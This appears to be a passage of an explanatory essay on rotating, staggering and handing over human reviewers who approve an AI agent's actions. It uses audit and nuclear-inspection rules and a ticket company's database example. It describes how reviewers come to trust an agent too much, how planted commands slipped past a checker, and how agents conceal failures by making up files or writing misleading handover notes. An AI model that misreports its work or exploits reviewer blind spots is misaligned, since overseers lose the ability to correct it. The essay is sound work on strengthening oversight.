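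The drawback is that reviewers come back to their own past decisions. Auditing rules deal with this by keeping people away for years. In the US, both lead and review partners can serve a client for five years and must then stay away for five. Gipper and colleagues note that lead partners could previously serve for seven years and return after two. When regulators tightened the rule, many large accounting firms supported rotation but asked for shorter absences, arguing that continuity and knowledge of the client improve audits. The European Union limits partners to seven years and makes them wait three before returning.

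The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to watch the operators' daily work, and it normally doesn't send them back to a plant where they have served. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) allows exceptions after at least four years in other posts. The NRC considers, among other things, whether the plant's senior managers have changed since the inspector left, presumably because the inspector's closeness to the old managers no longer matters once they are gone. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a change of underlying model, though a reviewer might carry their trust in the old model over to the new one.

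A company with four engineers can't keep one off review duty for five years, but when reviewers return, it can keep them off particular decisions. For example, whoever approved the migration would pass the request to delete orders-2 to a colleague.

Members of a pool may also share a blind spot or an interest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval oversee it, but the agent saves work for every engineer at the ticket company. Having someone from accounting review deletions as well would add a reviewer who has less to gain and knows what orders-2 is for.

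### Staggered terms

If all the reviewers are replaced at once, only newcomers will be overseeing the agent. Staggered terms prevent this by replacing one person at a time. The European Union requires accounting firms to rotate the most senior people on an audit this way, and to be able to show regulators that they do.

Gipper and colleagues found that audits were disrupted more when the lead and review partners changed together, which gives the rule some support. However, they caution that both partners may have been changed in response to trouble at the client.

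Suppose three reviewers serve staggered 18-month terms, with one replaced every six months, and the company assigns requests at random. On the day of a changeover, the three have served for 0, 6 and 12 months. The model of term length gives them expected detection rates of 0.20, 0.32 and 0.33, or 0.28 on average. If all three changed at once, the average that day would be 0.20. The long-run average is 0.31 either way, so staggering mainly protects against an attacker who waits for a handover. If the company also kept deletion requests away from the newcomer at first, the expected detection rate for those requests would be 0.32.

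The disadvantage is that a newcomer joins people with settled habits. If two colleagues approve every deletion of an idle server, the newcomer will probably learn that this is normal, whereas an entirely new team would have nobody to learn it from.

### A minimum tour as well as a maximum

NRC resident inspectors normally stay at a plant for at least four years and leave after ten at most. The minimum prevents the agency from moving inspectors soon after they have learned the plant, though they can still leave for a promotion or by choice. A promotion to senior resident at the same plant doesn't restart the ten-year limit.

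According to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners raised the maximum from seven years in September 2025 because the agency kept struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explained that residents live near their plants, so the limit forced them to move at least every seven years. Because the decision was about staffing, it provides little evidence of how fast inspectors lose their independence. The assessment that the commissioners ordered will cover recruitment and retention, not whether inspectors miss more in years eight to ten.

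The agency also tries to protect inspectors' independence during a tour. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires residents to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Managers observe each inspector at work once a year where practicable, and consider whether the inspector independently verifies what the operator reports. At the ticket company, a reviewer could spend a week each year reviewing another team's agent, to have something to compare their own agent with.

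Such measures are easy to drop when an organisation is under pressure. In 2025 the NRC gave itself its worst rating, red, for "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed this to the government shutdown and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

### Learning beside the outgoing reviewer

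Shadowing teaches a newcomer things that are hard to write down, such as which departments never answer messages and how the agent phrases a guess. Records of audit hours suggest that shadowing can spare an incoming audit partner much of the usual extra work.

The NRC lets a successor start at a reactor site up to 12 months before the incumbent leaves. At plants that make nuclear fuel, it aims for about three months of overlap, but a sudden departure may leave no time for any (*Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program*, 2026). Managers then have to send other qualified inspectors or judge whether the new inspector's past experience is enough. These rules show what a cautious regulator considers sensible, but they aren't evidence that overlap helps inspectors find more problems.

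Shadowing probably teaches much less than doing the job, because the newcomer only watches someone click "approve". If it taught as quickly, three months of shadowing would raise a newcomer's detection rate in the model from 0.20 to about 0.30. Shadowing also shows the newcomer how much checking the outgoing reviewer considers enough, which is a problem if that reviewer has become complacent.

The ticket company could reduce both problems by having the newcomer record a decision on each request before seeing the outgoing reviewer's. When they disagree, either the newcomer lacks a fact or the outgoing reviewer has stopped checking requests carefully. A third engineer should settle some of these disagreements, because the outgoing reviewer may be able to persuade the newcomer to back down every time.

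### Two decisions on one request

Pairing goes further than shadowing by giving both people a veto. Suppose a newcomer catches 20% of dangerous requests and a colleague with a year's experience catches 33%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.80 × 0.67, or 46%. Out of 20 dangerous requests, the pair would stop about nine, compared with six or seven for the colleague alone. If each wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 harmless requests, wrongful refusals rise from 49 to about 96.

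Lawmakers have treated a second opinion as a partial substitute for turnover. The European Union normally limits an accounting firm to ten years with a client, but member states can extend this to 24 years if a second firm joins the audit, or to 20 years if the client instead invites competing bids.

But two people who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated checker missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. The commands that got past the checker were probably harder for people to recognise too. A pair at the ticket company would do no better than one person if the screen didn't mention accounting.

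Pairing a newcomer with a veteran loses most of its value if the newcomer sees the veteran's answer first and defers to it, or if each assumes the other has checked. The two should therefore decide separately. The newcomer then provides some protection even when the veteran has been captured, and the veteran supplies knowledge the newcomer lacks.

### Facts, conclusions and inherited trust

A written handover is the easiest way to pass on knowledge of a system. When a European company changes its accounting firm, the European Union requires the old firm to let the new one see the reports it gave the client's audit committee and what it told regulators. The old firm must also be able to prove that it did so.

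A handover can pass on mistaken trust as well. Compare two notes that an outgoing reviewer at the ticket company might leave:

- "Accounting reads refund records from orders-2 on the first of each month. Confirmed with accounting on 3 March."
- "The agent is reliable about idle servers. No need to check those."

The successor can confirm the note about accounting with one message because it is a fact. The note about idle servers is a conclusion, and a successor who believes it will approve the deletion without checking the servers. If the outgoing reviewer has been captured, the successor inherits the capture through notes like this.

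The two bank studies fit this distinction. Handovers went well in Argentina, where officers passed on financial records, and badly in India, where they had little but impressions to pass on. The banks differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A handover can do more harm than good if newcomers inherit mistaken trust from the reviewers they replace. Suppose good notes raise a newcomer's starting detection rate in the model from 0.20 to 0.35. With 18-month terms, average detection rises from 0.31 to 0.35 if no mistaken trust comes with the notes. But if half of all captured reviewers pass their trust on, about 23% of newcomers will eventually start out captured, and the average falls to 0.27, which is worse than having no handover. The benefit and the harm cancel out when about a third of captured reviewers pass their trust on. These figures are invented, but they show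 why the contents of the notes matter.

Banning conclusions would be a mistake, though, because they make up much of what an experienced reviewer knows. "The agent calls a server unused after checking only seven days" sums up hundreds of requests and may be the most useful line in the file. It is also safer than the note about idle servers, because the company can lose a database if a reassurance is wrong, whereas a mistaken warning takes up some of the successor's time. Warnings can still be unfair, and the NRC's definition of an objective inspector rules out antagonism towards a plant's operator as well as partiality.

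A sensible solution is to hand over the facts first and the conclusions later. On the first day, the newcomer would get the facts, each with its source and date, and a list of what the outgoing reviewer never checked. They would use these to re-examine the agent's standing permissions and make their own decisions on 20 past requests. They would then read their predecessor's conclusions and compare them with their own. The dates matter because facts go out of date, as Alexey Grigorev discovered when an old record of his platform turned up on a new laptop.

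### Notes written by the AI

A busy company will be tempted to let the agent draft the handover, since it has a record of every request and can do so in seconds. The new reviewer would then learn the job from the system under review. Hiding the agent's explanations on the approval screen achieves little if the reviewer reads the same explanations in the handover file.

This can do harm even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose it writes in March that orders-2 "appears to be a leftover from the migration", and its June handover notes shorten this to "orders-2: migration leftover". A reviewer who starts in July reads the note in the company's own file, where nothing marks it as a guess. Each new reviewer is also less able to correct the notes than the last, while the agent's version of events stays the same.

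Agents can also conceal failures deliberately. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents did this, for example by making up files. They recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw logs. That would expose a false claim about what the agent did, but it would not reveal that accounting needs orders-2, because the logs don't contain that fact either.

The company's own software should therefore use fixed rules to fill in whatever it can, including each server's owner, a year of connections and every permission the agent holds. If an AI drafts the rest, each statement should link to a record, and the outgoing reviewer should personally write the list of unchecked items. A second AI model could look for errors, although it might share the first one's blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that someone has deliberately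 deleted, and an agent that invents a summary shouldn't write handover notes.

### A test before the first approval

A qualifying test shows whether training and handover have worked. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) already requires something similar of new resident inspectors, who go through a site readiness assessment and appear before a practical assessment board.

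For AI reviewers, the test could mix seeded errors with harmless requests. It needs a fair number of errors to be reliable. With five seeded errors and a pass mark of four, 19% of people who catch half of all bad requests would pass, and 26% of people who catch 80% would fail. With 20 seeded errors and a pass mark of 14, those figures drop to 6% and 9%. The test also needs a limit on wrongful refusals.

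The conditions should resemble the real job. If all 20 errors arrive in one morning, the candidate will expect them and read more carefully than usual. Spreading them over a three-month shadowing period would mean about one every three working days. Some should be recognisable to any database engineer and others should look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the company, because a candidate who catches only the first kind is still a system novice.

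Testing candidates reduces their independence little unless the outgoing reviewer writes the test. A reviewer who trusts the agent about idle servers won't think to include a bad request about one. Past incidents and suggestions from other departments are better sources of test errors, and the company needs new errors for each test because candidates talk to their predecessors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

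Some measures apply throughout a reviewer's term. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. At high-stakes moments, the screen could also display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For orders-2, the answer would be that a server with no connections for a week has no users.

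Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue, so the same person may return to the queue the next day. This avoids using novices, but it doesn't bring in anyone without a stake in earlier approvals. They suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, rotation or retraining, so someone who keeps catching errors might never have to leave. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

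Their paper argues from earlier research and doesn't test these measures on reviewers. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, everyone chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, but people without AI experience still usually gave up a correct first choice when the AI argued against it in text. They might have done worse without choosing first.

A recorded first decision may therefore be more useful to the company than to the novice. If a new reviewer first rejects the deletion of orders-2 and then approves it after reading the agent's explanation, the software can send the request to a second person, so the newcomer's doubt has some effect even if they can't defend it.

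### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets standards for overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

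These duties don't apply yet in December 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were originally due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. The Act's AI literacy provisions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

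The ticket company's agent probably isn't high-risk, because maintaining a concert website isn't one of the Act's listed uses. If the same standards applied, rotating database engineers new to the company could probably meet them after some training. The Act sets no minimum length of service and doesn't require a test with planted errors. Temporary workers with no technical background would struggle much more, since they couldn't interpret a request to delete a server or recognise an unusual one. They might also lack authority in practice if refusing a request meant arguing with the manager who hired them.

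Awareness of automation bias is the easiest requirement to document, but it may achieve the least. Bad advice still misled doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. A company could therefore have a certificate for every reviewer and still approve most of the dangerous requests. The duty to provide support may be more useful if regulators interpret it to include a proper handover and enough time to read it.

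The Act sets stricter requirements for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

### A roster for the ticket company

Suppose the ticket company has four engineers, A to D. Two of them review requests at any time, each for a 12-month term, and one of the two is replaced every six months. In the model, 12-month terms are nearly as good as terms of the best length.

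| Months | Reviewer in second half of term | Reviewer in first half of term | Shadowing for the last three months | Database work only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | B | C | D |
| 7–12 | B | C | D | A |
| 13–18 | C | D | A | B |
| 19–24 | D | A | B | C |

Each engineer spends a year reviewing and then a year mostly running databases by hand, which keeps their skills up. The shadowing engineer makes practice decisions on real requests but cannot approve them, and must pass the test containing 20 seeded errors before taking over. A returning reviewer does not review any request that depends on an approval they gave in an earlier term.

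Suppose four of the 20 daily requests involve deletions or new permissions. Both reviewers decide those separately, and either can refuse. They split the other 16 at random, so each handles 12 requests a day. The more experienced reviewer spends 15 minutes per request, or three hours a day, and the newer one spends 25 minutes, or five hours a day. One experienced person could handle the whole queue in five hours, so the arrangement adds about three hours of reviewing a day. The shadowing engineer spends another hour and 40 minutes on the four high-risk requests.

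Suppose the agent asks to delete orders-2 on the first day of month 7, when C has just taken over from A. The request goes to both B and C. Each sees the exact command, the server's owner and a year of connections, and must write down what would break if the agent is wrong. They see the agent's explanation only after entering a provisional decision. B may have learned to trust the agent about idle servers, but C sees that accounting owns this one and messages them. If nobody in accounting answers, the software keeps the server.

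The roster could still fail if the inventory is wrong. If someone copied "migration leftover" into it from the agent's notes, both reviewers would read the same mistake. The connection records come from a different source and would show activity on the first of every month, so the screen should always include them.

An unexpected resignation is harder to plan for. If B leaves in month 8, D has not yet started shadowing. A could return for a few months while D prepares, but would then be back in charge of a queue where many requests depend on A's own recent decisions. C would have to decide those requests after only a month in the job.
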